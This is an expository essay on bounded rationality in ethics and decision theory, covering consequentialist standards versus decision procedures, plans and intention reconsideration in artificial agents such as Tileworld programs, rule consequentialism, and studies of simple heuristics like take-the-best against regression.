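The usual reply is that maximising was never meant to be a method for deciding. In 1876 the philosopher F. H. Bradley complained that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, would require "an incessant practical casuistry". The utilitarian John Austin had denied this earlier in the century, as Pettit recounts, writing that no sound utilitarian ever thought "the lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to a common weal". Henry Sidgwick later argued more generally that people need not consciously aim at the end that makes their acts right. If they produce more happiness by acting from other motives, utilitarians have reason to prefer those motives.

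Bales (1971) made this into a general defence in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had argued that utilitarianism was unacceptable because it was hard to apply. Bales answered that they had failed to distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions.

Railton (1984) introduced the terms that many philosophers now use. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people facing a choice should try to determine which act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the person decides. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living as the objective view requires, and decides in whatever way helps them do so. Railton defined the objective view in terms of actual outcomes but noted that his main arguments would also work with expected ones.

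Some of his examples are about time. In an emergency, a person who stops to compare consequences may be too late to help, and nobody needs to deliberate about which shoelace to tie first. The more interesting ones involve deliberation that makes a person less likely to act well. A timid employee knows that if she thinks about whether to ask for a raise, she will probably lose her nerve. Suppose she asks 10% of the time when she thinks it over and 90% of the time when she walks straight into her manager's office. If half of all requests succeed and a raise is worth $2,000, thinking it over earns her $100 on average and walking straight in earns her $900. Asking is the better act in both cases, but she is more likely to do it if she doesn't deliberate first.

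Railton also describes Juan, who does a great deal for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan says that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could if everyone were always asking who was in greatest need. He doesn't consult this argument when he does things for Linda, but the standard still affects what he does, because he would live differently if he stopped believing that his life was morally defensible.

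R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) similarly divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people rely on fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they consider the consequences of particular acts or decide which simple principles to teach. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who could think critically about everything and would need no simple principles. He contrasted it with a "prole", who can't think critically at all and has to get principles from other people. Hare thought that everyone resembles both to some degree, and that part of moral skill is knowing when to think like each.

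According to Hare, people need critical thinking when their simple principles conflict. In one of his examples, a man has promised his children a picnic on the river, and then an old friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon. Hare says that critical thinking should reach the judgements of a careful utilitarian. Bergström doubts that this can help the man, because if nobody can make those judgements, people can only settle conflicts with further ordinary rules, including rules about which rules matter more. This objection is fair if the judgements have to cover everything that will follow from an act, but it is less convincing for the picnic, where the man can foresee most of what matters, including how disappointed his children will be.

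### Choosing a method by its results

If the standard doesn't require people to calculate, the natural view is that they should decide in whatever way will lead to the best outcome. Ord (2005) discusses this view in *Consequentialism and decision procedures* and notes that writers usually mention it only briefly, even though it might imply that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether. The employee's case shows how this could happen, but in other cases calculating clearly gets better results. For example, someone planning a delivery round with 12 stops should let her phone compare the routes.

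In later work, Ord places this answer within the broader view that consequences determine the value of everything, including rules, motives, institutions and climates. Ord (2008), in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, adds that something can be best in one role but not in another. For example, the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best ones for her to aspire to.

The same is true of methods. One of Railton's examples is a man who becomes awkward at parties whenever he wonders how to behave. Acting naturally would be the best method for him to use, but it may be the worst one for him to try to use. Similarly, the method that works best for a chess grandmaster might be a bad one to teach beginners, who can't yet tell which moves are promising.

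Some philosophers doubt that a method can be "right" in any sense beyond being the best one. *Ord on global consequentialism* (2009) compares methods to climates. Once people agree on which climate would be best, they have nothing left to disagree about, but people who agree on which act would have the best consequences can still disagree about whether it's right, for example because it breaks a promise. If methods are like climates in this way, saying that someone ought to use a method may just mean that adopting it would be a good act. This view is compatible with the advice to choose methods by their results, but it raises the question of what it means to call a method rational.

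### When a sensible method leads to a worse act

The woman who booked the $149 hotel room had a sensible method, but it led her to reject a better $100 room. Thorstad calls this the problem of "rational irrationality". The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

One way to avoid saying this is to lower the standard for acts, so that a good-enough room is a rational choice. Another is to say that an act is rational when the method that produced it is, so that the woman's booking was rational if she searched sensibly. The second solution is usually traced to Simon, who wrote in the 1970s that behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

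Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* also defines behaviour as substantively rational when it is appropriate to a person's goals, given the conditions they face. His example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of certain nutrients without too many calories. The prices and contents of the foods determine the answer, whatever method anyone uses to find it.

Simon also describes an experiment in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence, where one symbol came up 70% of the time. They looked for patterns and predicted each symbol about as often as it appeared, which made them right only 58% of the time. Always predicting the more common symbol would have made them right 70% of the time. Looking for patterns is a sensible habit in general, so their guesses might count as procedurally rational, even though they were not substantively rational,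 Simon's other definition.

Simon could therefore have said that an act can pass one test and fail the other. But for problems such as finding the shortest tour, he wanted to replace the theory of best solutions with a theory of efficient ways to find good ones. He saw no point in prescribing a best solution that nobody could find with an acceptable amount of computing.

Thorstad assesses both acts and methods of deciding, each by its own maximising standard. Booking a room is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a method of choosing is rational if no other method has higher expected utility. The effort of comparing rooms counts against a method but not against a room, so a rational method can lead to an irrational booking, as it did for the woman. Knight's phrase sounds paradoxical only because it uses one word for both the act and the method.

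### The bat and the ball

Thorstad tests the idea that acts inherit their rationality on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many intelligent people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. They seem to read "$1.00 more than the ball" as just "$1.00".

Checking every answer takes effort, so people who get the puzzle wrong may have been reasonable not to check. Suppose that a check takes 10 cents' worth of effort, a mistake costs $1, and quick answers to questions like this are wrong 5% of the time. Checking every answer then uses 10 cents' worth of effort per question, whereas never checking loses 5 cents per question on average. Never checking is the better policy, even though it lets through one mistake in every twenty questions. Thorstad cites evidence that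 people who get the puzzle wrong often know they might be mistaken, which suggests that they monitor their thinking and take a reasonable risk.

He concludes that they were rational to let the quick answer stand, but that their reasoning and the belief it produced were bad. Someone who thinks that rationality passes down from higher levels can't say this. On that view, if the decision not to check was rational, then so were the reasoning, the belief and any bet they made based on it.

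A defender of that view could reply that the answer is false but not irrational. Thorstad points out that people withdraw their answer when shown the mistake, but people also withdraw reasonable beliefs. A traveller who trusted last week's timetable will change her mind when she sees the new one, though her earlier belief was not irrational. However, she learns something new, whereas the person with the puzzle already had everything needed to get it right. That is enough to find some fault with the person's reasoning, so the puzzle supports Thorstad's view.

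The fault lies in the reasoning because a few more seconds of thought would have corrected it. Chess is a harder case for Thorstad because Howard-Snyder can see the whole board too, so by the same standard she acts irrationally whenever she misses the best move, even if no human could find it. Thorstad can soften this by allowing that rationality comes in degrees, so that a decent move may be highly rational without being fully rational. But on his view, people still hardly ever choose with full rationality in complicated situations.

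His other main example is less persuasive. A mother who is busy working out how to pay for food and electricity takes out too large a loan, can't repay it, and loses the family's home. Thorstad thinks she divided her attention rationally, but he also thinks her family can blame her for the loan, and he infers that taking it was irrational. Many people would excuse her for the reason he gives, that she had more urgent things to think about. The loan can be a mistake without being her fault. Thorstad also thinks how she decided should usually get at least as much emphasis as what she chose. Someone who believes people deserve help unless their own irrationality caused their problems would then have reason to house her.

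Pettit's version of consequentialism combines the two questions differently. He holds that agents should choose both an option and a way of deciding so as to maximise expected value. This seems to make the option and the way of deciding a single package. As a package, taking the first room that meets four conditions could be better than spending an evening comparing rooms, even though it ends in a worse room. But if we judge only the whole package, we can't tell that the booking was the weak part, which the woman needs to know if she can still cancel.

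### A standard that nobody can apply

Separating the standard from the method answers the argument from inability, but some philosophers think it leaves the standard without a practical role. Holly Smith has argued since the 1980s that moral principles should help people decide what to do as well as explain which acts were right. In *Making Morality Work* (2018) she keeps a demanding principle as the account of what is right and adds simpler rules for people who can't apply it. Andrić objects that her proposal, like one by Fred Feldman, doesn't meet reasonable conditions for a decision procedure, which include being simple and making people likely to act as their moral theory requires.

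The problem also arises for theories that don't tell people to maximise. According to *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), Feldman thinks it arises for any moral theory on which what is right depends on facts that people may not know. Andrić's example is a theory that forbids violating anyone's rights. A person who opens a door and injures somebody behind it may have had no way of knowing that the theory forbade opening it.

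A standard can also be useful to people who can't apply it directly. Researchers could tell that Keld Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was nearly the shortest only because they had a definition of the best tour. But a standard helps in this way only when people can measure how far they are from meeting it, and Ana has no way to tell how far her choice of job falls short of the best one.

Bernard Williams had a different worry. He wrote in 1973 that if consequentialism requires people not to think like consequentialists, it may have to "usher itself from the scene". Sidgwick had partly accepted this. He thought that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Williams later called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial officials who imposed rules they didn't believe in themselves.

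Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells everyone to believe some other theory. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that being self-effacing does not make a theory false. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes sure that anyone who believes the true theory of rationality does badly by its standards. People would have good reason to forget the theory, but Satan's interference would not change which theory was true.

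That is a convincing answer about truth, but if everyone forgot the standard for good, nobody would notice when the methods they had learned stopped working. By contrast, a tightrope walker who puts the value of concentration out of her mind while she is on the rope can think about it again once she is down, and perhaps decide to take up something safer. Juan could likewise change his life if he came to think it indefensible. There is also a moral objection to the secrecy that Sidgwick contemplated, since it involves deceiving people about why they should follow the rules. A maximiser therefore has reasons to prefer methods that people can openly discuss and revise, where such methods are available.

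The last objection is that people can't identify the best method any more than they can identify the best act. Bergström criticises Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, on this point. Tännsjö believes that consistently trying to maximise expected utility probably leads to better results in the long run than any other strategy, but he admits that there is no good argument for this. The regress returns if we treat the best method as a standard too and look for a method of choosing methods.

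People can still compare the methods they know about. A delivery firm can try two ways of planning routes on last month's orders and keep the one that gave shorter routes, without knowing whether a third would be better. Comparisons like this justify preferring one method to another, which is less than the standard requires but often enough to act on. They are hardest to make for choices that come up only once or twice in a lifetime, because there are few or no past cases to test the methods on.

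### From choosing acts to forming beliefs

Thorstad's recent work applies the same distinction to inquiry, the process of gathering and weighing evidence. He uses Abelard Podgorski's example of delay. Many theories of rational belief imply that people should believe what their evidence supports as soon as they have that evidence. How long they may reasonably take depends on how they should think about new evidence and how much time that requires.

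Thorstad describes two conclusions one could draw from cases in which sensible thinking leads to incoherent beliefs. If sensible thinking makes the resulting beliefs rational, the traditional rules against incoherence may be false. If beliefs and thinking must be judged separately, those rules may be true but leave out something important, since people could have obeyed them only by thinking wastefully. He adopts the second view in his 2023 paper but allows for readers who prefer the first.

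In *Inquiry under bounds*, a post about his account, Thorstad defends judging inquiry by its consequences. He argues this explains why people should think longer about more important matters, and why some shortcuts are worse than others. It may be fine to assume that a tree in one's home town is a pine, but not that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary, because the second assumption risks much greater harm. He also uses it to defend some apparent biases. A person who doesn't know when George Washington was born might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust from there. The estimate will tend to be too close to 1776, but Thorstad thinks stopping at that estimate can be fully rational.

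He makes a similar claim about logic. People should notice some of what follows from their beliefs but needn't notice all of it, and he uses chess to argue that consequences can settle how much they should notice. This raises a difficulty for his separate standard for acts, because expected utility depends on probabilities. The standard has to specify whether to use the probabilities of a player who sees everything that follows from the position or of one who has thought for a sensible length of time. The first choice makes nearly every human move irrational. The second makes the rationality of a move depend partly on how much thinking was worth doing, so the two levels are no longer fully separate.

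## Plans and general rules as ways to save thought

Plans and general rules save thought by settling questions in advance. Someone who decided in March to spend a week in Wales in August doesn't keep comparing Wales with other places, and someone who has promised to return a book doesn't usually work out whether returning it would do the most good. But circumstances change and no rule fits every case, so people who stick to a plan or a rule will sometimes do worse than if they had thought again.

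### How a plan narrows the question

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions, which are commitments to do something later, are distinct from beliefs and desires. A woman can want both to go to the cinema on Friday evening and to stay at home, but once she intends to go to the cinema, she treats the question as settled.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who has decided to attend a meeting. Her plan narrows her problem to how to get there on time. She can ignore any option that would make her miss it, and she can arrange the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

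This works only if her plans are consistent with one another and fairly stable, since someone who keeps reconsidering a plan saves no thought by having made it. Plans can also leave a lot open. If she means to buy a book after lunch, she needn't decide yet how to pay. Spending all her cash at lunch would ruin a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not a plan that leaves the method of payment open. She only has to fill in the missing steps in time to carry the plan out.

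Bratman and his co-authors outlined a computer program that would plan in this way. New options come from the program's reasoning about how to carry out its existing plans and from changes it detects in its surroundings. A filter discards options that conflict with those plans, and the program weighs only the rest. The filter has to be much quicker than the weighing to be worth having. It might, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time, and so sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan or block one that doesn't.

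Some options are too important to discard like this, so the program also has an override. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani imagines someone who has booked a train and a hotel to see a musical in New York, and then hears that a favourite artist is playing in Washington. The concert conflicts with the trip, so the filter would normally discard it. The override lets the person consider it anyway, though they may still choose the musical.

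Bratman and colleagues describe Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to fix a computer display. Rosie brings a new picture tube because it expects the old one to have burnt out. They then consider six ways the visit could go.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking took more time than it was worth |
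| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

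In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube, but would have chosen the other one if it had compared them. Bratman and his co-authors don't count this against the robot's design, because comparing the tubes and switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

No override can get every case right. To reconsider only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would have to know the result in advance, and could then switch without reconsidering. Designers can only trade missed improvements for wasted thinking, or the reverse. If new tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to fitting one, even though this will waste time on some old tubes that need replacing anyway.

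### Experiments on how often to reconsider

In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated world, Tileworld, for testing programs of this kind. The program moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while holes appear and disappear. Cariani gives a formula that Pollack and Ringuette used for choosing between holes:

likely value = points / (d + 2t₁ + 2t₂ + …)

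Here d is the distance from the program to the hole, and each t is the distance from the hole to one of the tiles needed to fill it. A 60-point hole that is 4 steps from the program and needs two tiles, 3 and 5 steps from the hole, has a likely value of 60 / (4 + 6 + 10) = 3.

Once the program has chosen a hole, it considers switching to a new one only if the new one is worth more by a set margin. If the margin is 20, a program on its way to a 60-point hole will consider switching to an 85-point hole but not to a 75-point one.

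The original Tileworld was a poor test of filtering, because a filter can't save much time when weighing up the options takes hardly any. Pollack later explained in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that filling holes was the only goal and each hole had a fixed score, so agents had very little to deliberate about.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the filter with a timetable for reconsidering. One program reconsidered at every clock tick, another after a fixed number of ticks, and a third only when it had finished its current task. By Cariani's account, the third did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering. Constant reconsideration did better when the world changed very fast, because a program that doesn't reconsider during a task may walk all the way to a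 hole that has already disappeared.

How often a program should replan also depends on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick, and making a plan takes four. A program that plans once arrives after 14 ticks, but one that replans before every step needs 50. If making a plan takes only one tick, the times are 11 and 20, so constant replanning causes much less delay.

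Pollack then ran a larger test in a richer Tileworld, where the program also had to manage its fuel and earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 runs in all. The most committed program seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed. The most committed program scored higher on average at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates, though not enormous.

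The benefit of commitment first rose and then fell as the world got faster. In slow worlds there was usually time to think about everything. As the pace increased, time spent thinking did more harm, but so did missing a good opportunity, and eventually the second harm became as large as the first. In the fastest world both programs failed at nearly everything. Pollack did not find the advantage for constant reconsideration that Cariani reports from the earlier experiment, perhaps because her most committed program could still reconsider occasionally.

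All these programs had a fixed level of commitment. A decade after Kinny and Georgeff, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had a program estimate as it ran whether reconsidering was worth more than acting. It outperformed programs with fixed policies, but Schut and Wooldridge had given it accurate statistics about how its world changed. Cariani proposes a less demanding test, in which the program reconsiders when a new option is much better on some measure it can check with almost no computation, such as points or distance. He has not yet compared this test with the other methods in simulations.

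### Ross's promise and the case for rules

A general rule settles a question for many people and occasions at once. In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person he had made it to, while breaking it would let him produce 1,001 units for someone he had promised nothing. The two acts were otherwise equally good. Ross did not think he had a duty to break the promise, and held that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

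Someone who judges each act by its expected outcome has to disagree, given those numbers. But nobody has such numbers in real life, and people's estimates tend to favour what they already want to do. If people who would like to get out of a promise overrate the benefits of breaking it by 2 units on average, an apparent gain of 1 unit is on average a loss of 1.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives bias of this kind as one of several reasons for deciding by rules. Others are that people lack information, that getting it can be more trouble than it is worth, and that they make mistakes, especially in a hurry.

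Hooker's remaining reason is trust. If we knew that others would lie to us or steal from us whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would spend a lot on protecting ourselves and be slow to cooperate. He thinks nearly all consequentialists therefore agree that people should make most everyday moral decisions by familiar rules, such as those against violence, theft, lying and breaking promises.

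A method can be worth using even if it never selects the best act. Hooker compares two methods that each select 1,000 acts. One selects the best act 990 times and a disastrous one 10 times, while the other always selects an act slightly worse than the best. If each disastrous act falls short of the best by 1,000 units and each slightly worse act by 1 unit, the first method loses 10,000 units in total and the second loses 1,000.

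The disagreement is over whether rules also determine which acts are right. Suppose a woman's boss asks if she left work early yesterday. She follows the rule against lying and says yes, although a lie would almost certainly have gone undetected and the truth was likely to cause tension between them. If the lie had the higher expected value, a maximising standard for acts implies that she should have lied.

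Rule consequentialism implies that she was right to tell the truth. On Hooker's version, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and the best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if most people internalised it. His essay *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* finds an early form of the idea in George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules with the good of mankind in mind and then let those rules guide our actions.

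### Rule worship and collapse

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that this is "rule worship". If the point of having a rule is to do good, it seems irrational to follow it when one knows that breaking it would do more good.

Such cases keep turning up, so adding an exception for each one eventually turns the rule about promises into "keep your promises unless breaking them would be better", which is just maximising case by case. This is known as the collapse objection. R. M. Hare observed that rules grow very quickly as exceptions are added, and his example of a principle that mentions only three features of acts takes 43 words.

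Hooker answers the collapse objection well by pointing out that people have to learn the rules. Suppose the first exception to the rule about promises would do 100 units of good, each further exception would do half as much as the last, and teaching each one would lose 30 units. The first two are worth adding, but the third would do only 25 units of good, so the best code leaves it out.

But this answer makes rule worship harder to avoid. Sooner or later somebody will face the situation that the third exception would have covered, and the best code will require her to keep the promise even though she sees that breaking it would be better. Hooker adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so she may break a minor promise to save a life, but not to make things slightly better. In less serious cases, he is therefore defending what Smart objected to.

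### Maxims that give way

Agrawal and Danks try to avoid both objections with what they call maxims, principles that people should follow by default and override in conditions that can be stated precisely. Their model is chess, where players learn to control the centre and castle the king. A player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves will happily give up the centre, since controlling it was only a means of winning. Players don't need a longer principle that lists every such exception, because they can look a few moves ahead when it seems worthwhile.

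In the formal version, following the maxim has a value of 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain or lose 2s, where s measures the stakes, and some further thought would reveal which. The person will override the maxim only if the answer is a gain, so the expected benefit of thinking is

0.5 × 2s + 0.5 × 0 = s

She should think about overriding the maxim only if s is greater than what she loses by thinking. If she loses 5, she should follow the maxim when s is 1 and stop to think when s is 1,000. Agrawal and Danks apply this to someone whose friend asks where his weapon is. Normally there may be little reason to consider lying. If the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt somebody, the stakes are high enough to justify considering a lie and then telling it.

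The equal odds are a simplification that doesn't suit a maxim that is usually right. If overriding the maxim would be an improvement only one time in a hundred, the benefit of thinking in the high-stakes case falls from 1,000 to 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. How readily people should question a maxim therefore depends on how often it is right as well as on the stakes.

This is a convincing answer to the collapse objection. Maxims can stay short because people handle unusual cases by thinking about them, and people don't need to think about most cases if they can easily tell which ones require it.

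They avoid rule worship by denying that a maxim has any authority over a person who can see that breaking it would be better. But in Ross's case, he already knows that the figures are 1,000 and 1,001, so following a maxim would save him no thought, and by their reasoning he should break the promise. They could reply that in real life a possible gain of one unit would never be worth investigating. This explains why a firm habit of keeping promises is good, but Ross claimed that he should keep the promise even when he knows the figures.

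The model also assumes that thinking always produces the right answer, which leaves out Hooker's point about bias. Suppose that overriding a maxim would gain 2,000 units in 10% of cases and lose 2,000 in the rest. A woman recognises all the good cases, but also talks herself into overriding the maxim in a fifth of the bad ones. Thinking about it then has an expected value of

0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 2,000 = −160

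So she would do better not to think about it, even if thinking took no time or effort. The principle that information can't hurt if it takes no effort to get assumes that people draw the right conclusions from it. If she knows this about herself, the consequences of reopening some rules give her a reason to treat them as closed to argument.

Agrawal and Danks also see support for their account in how people behave. In the "dictator game", one person decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has to accept the split. People tend to give away a smaller share when the sum is larger, perhaps half of $10 but only 40% of $500. That fits a maxim of fairness that gives way when more is at stake, though it would also fit people simply being more tempted to keep $300 than $5.

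### Maximising over habits and codes

Bratman's theory raises a version of Smart's objection. He thinks that someone who carries on with a plan without reconsidering it is rational if this comes from reasonable habits of reconsidering, and that we can assess those habits "in a broadly consequentialist way". This applies something like maximising to habits instead of individual choices. But if the quality of her habits alone determined whether she was rational, she might have to carry on with her plan even after she had reconsidered it and seen that an alternative was now better.

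To avoid this, Bratman restricts the two-level test for reflective people. He suggests that an unrestricted version may be more suitable for designing a computer planner. This difference makes sense because a designer chooses the whole program in advance and can accept some bad results in return for better ones elsewhere, while a person facing a bad plan can still drop it.

Using plans and rules to save thought is compatible with maximising as a standard for acts. Rosie's designer looks for the override with the best results, and Agrawal and Danks assume from the start that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Rule consequentialism rejects that standard for acts, but still selects the code with the highest expected value. Critics call this combination incoherent because, they argue, a theory based on consequences should not require acts that make them worse.

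Hooker replies that the argument for rule consequentialism can begin with moral convictions instead of a commitment to producing the best consequences. One such conviction is that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it does slightly more good. He argues that rule consequentialism explains such convictions, and justifies them impartially, better than its rivals do. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* also considers the more obvious argument, that people should accept the theory because accepting it would have the best results. Hooker thinks this argument confuses two questions, since the most useful moral theory to believe may not be the correct one.

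People's limits still affect which rules belong in the best code, because they determine what people can learn and how often they will misjudge a case. But the argument for making that code the standard of right and wrong depends on the convictions. If someone thinks Ross should break his promise, given those numbers, the fact that people know little and think slowly gives her no reason to change her mind.

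## When simple rules give better results than optimising methods

According to the argument from performance, following a simple rule to save time doesn't always lead to worse choices, though people who do so usually expect slightly worse ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the term "less-is-more" for cases in which ignoring some of the data improves the results. They mean that more information makes results worse beyond some point, not that people do best with the least information.

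The simple rule is supposed to give better results than optimising even when thinking takes no time or effort. Maximisers therefore can't answer this argument by counting the time and effort of thinking, as they do when critics object that optimising takes too much of both.

### Overfitting and the three sources of error

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the problem with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They fitted increasingly flexible curves to random samples of 30 days. Each extra bend brought the curve closer to the sampled temperatures, but predictions for other days improved only up to three bends and then got worse. A curve with eleven bends can bend to fit one unusually warm day in March, and will then be wrong about the days on either side. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means fitting a method to chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

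The average squared error of a method's predictions has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average prediction, over all the samples someone might have collected, is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictability that remains however good the method is.

Suppose Ana takes the job at the established firm and wants to predict how long her journey to work will take. In the long run it will average 34 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 10 minutes. She could always predict 30 minutes, the average for her city, or predict the average of the journeys she has timed so far.

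The fixed prediction is 4 minutes too low, so its squared bias is 16, but it has no variance because it doesn't depend on her records. Her own average has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of journeys. The noise is 10² = 100 in both cases.

| Journeys timed | Error if she always predicts 30 minutes | Error if she predicts her own average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 + 0 + 100 = 116 | 0 + 25 + 100 = 125 |
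| 25 | 16 + 0 + 100 = 116 | 0 + 4 + 100 = 104 |

Ana does better if she ignores her own records after four journeys, but worse if she ignores them after 25. The change comes at the seventh journey, but she can't work this out because she would need to know that the true average is 34.

### Equal weighting and take-the-best

Researchers have mostly tested simple rules on comparisons, such as which of two cities has more homeless people per head. Each piece of evidence, or cue, has a value of 1 if it suggests a higher rate and 0 if it doesn't. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, give these values for four American cities:

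| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Homeless people per million** | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weighting, also called tallying, has two steps:

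1. Count the 1s for each city.
2. Choose the city with more of them, or guess if they are level.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed as a model of how people think, relies on a single cue:

1. Rank the cues by validity. To find a cue's validity, take all the known pairs in which one city has a 1 and the other a 0, and work out how often the city with the 1 has the higher rate. Rent control comes top, at 90%.
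2. Look up the top cue for both cities. If only one has a 1, choose that city and ignore the remaining cues.
3. If the cities are level, go on to the next cue. If no cues are left, guess.

To compare Chicago with New Orleans, take-the-best starts with rent control, which neither city has, and then chooses Chicago because it has few vacant homes. Equal weighting also chooses Chicago, by four cues to three. Both rules wrongly put New York above Chicago.

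Linear regression also adds up the cues, but gives them the weights that best fit the known cities, allowing for overlap between cues such as poverty and unemployment. Regression is a strong competitor. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes a case in which it predicted students' grades better than clinical psychologists did.

### Predicting new cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes said at conferences that equal weights could predict almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Distinguished audience members told him this was impossible. His comparison was slightly unfair, because only regression was tested on cases it had not already used.

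Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They used 20 data sets on subjects including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each set had 11 to 395 cases and 3 to 19 cues. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested its predictions on the other half.

Regression was correct on about 77% of the comparisons it had learned from, and take-the-best on about 75%. On new cases, take-the-best scored 71%, equal weighting 69% and regression 68%. Guessing would score 50%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

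Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression was modest and depended on the test conditions. Collins notes in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics* that regression used only the 1s and 0s. When it could use the actual figures, such as the unemployment rate, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Only two of the data sets had more than 100 cases, and many had between 10 and 30. On the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network that took days to compute beat take-the-best by about three points.

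The amount of data can change which method predicts better. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better after 20 cases, but regression predicted better after 100.

More flexible methods don't always overtake the take-the-best rule. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other learning methods at judging which of two German cities was larger. Take-the-best fell behind when the methods had many cities to learn from. But Henry Brighton later noticed that the test included the cities they had learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size, and he found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets.

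To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that differs in one respect. Whenever two cities are level on a cue, this version ranks the remaining cues again, taking into account what the earlier cues have revealed. This is a sensible use of information, but it bases each new ranking on fewer cases. Ordinary take-the-best predicted better in one artificial environment, while the re-ranking version predicted better in another, where the cues were unrelated. Bias hardly differed between the two versions, and nearly all of the difference in error came from variance. Simplicity alone therefore gives take-the-best no general advantage. It predicts better when the extra calculation would add more error through variance than it would remove by reducing bias.

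### Recent tests

Simple rules still did better in tests from 2025 and 2026 when data were scarce, although machine learning has improved greatly since these contests and newer methods have their own ways of limiting overfitting.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) tests clinical rules written with a language model's help against statistical and neural methods on two medical data sets, with training sets of 10 to 3,000 cases. The rules came first on both data sets at 10 and 50 cases, excluding one standard method that failed completely at 10. Several other methods overtook them as the training sets grew. The language model had probably learned a good deal about medicine beforehand, so the rules may have done well because of this knowledge as much as their simplicity.

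With plenty of data, the loss from using a simple method varies a lot. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, with a single four-level tree for predicting who will be unemployed for a long time. The small tree's R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was 5% lower, and using it made the resulting policy 1% to 8% less valuable. The tree fits on a sheet of paper and a caseworker can explain it, so an employment office might reasonably accept that loss.

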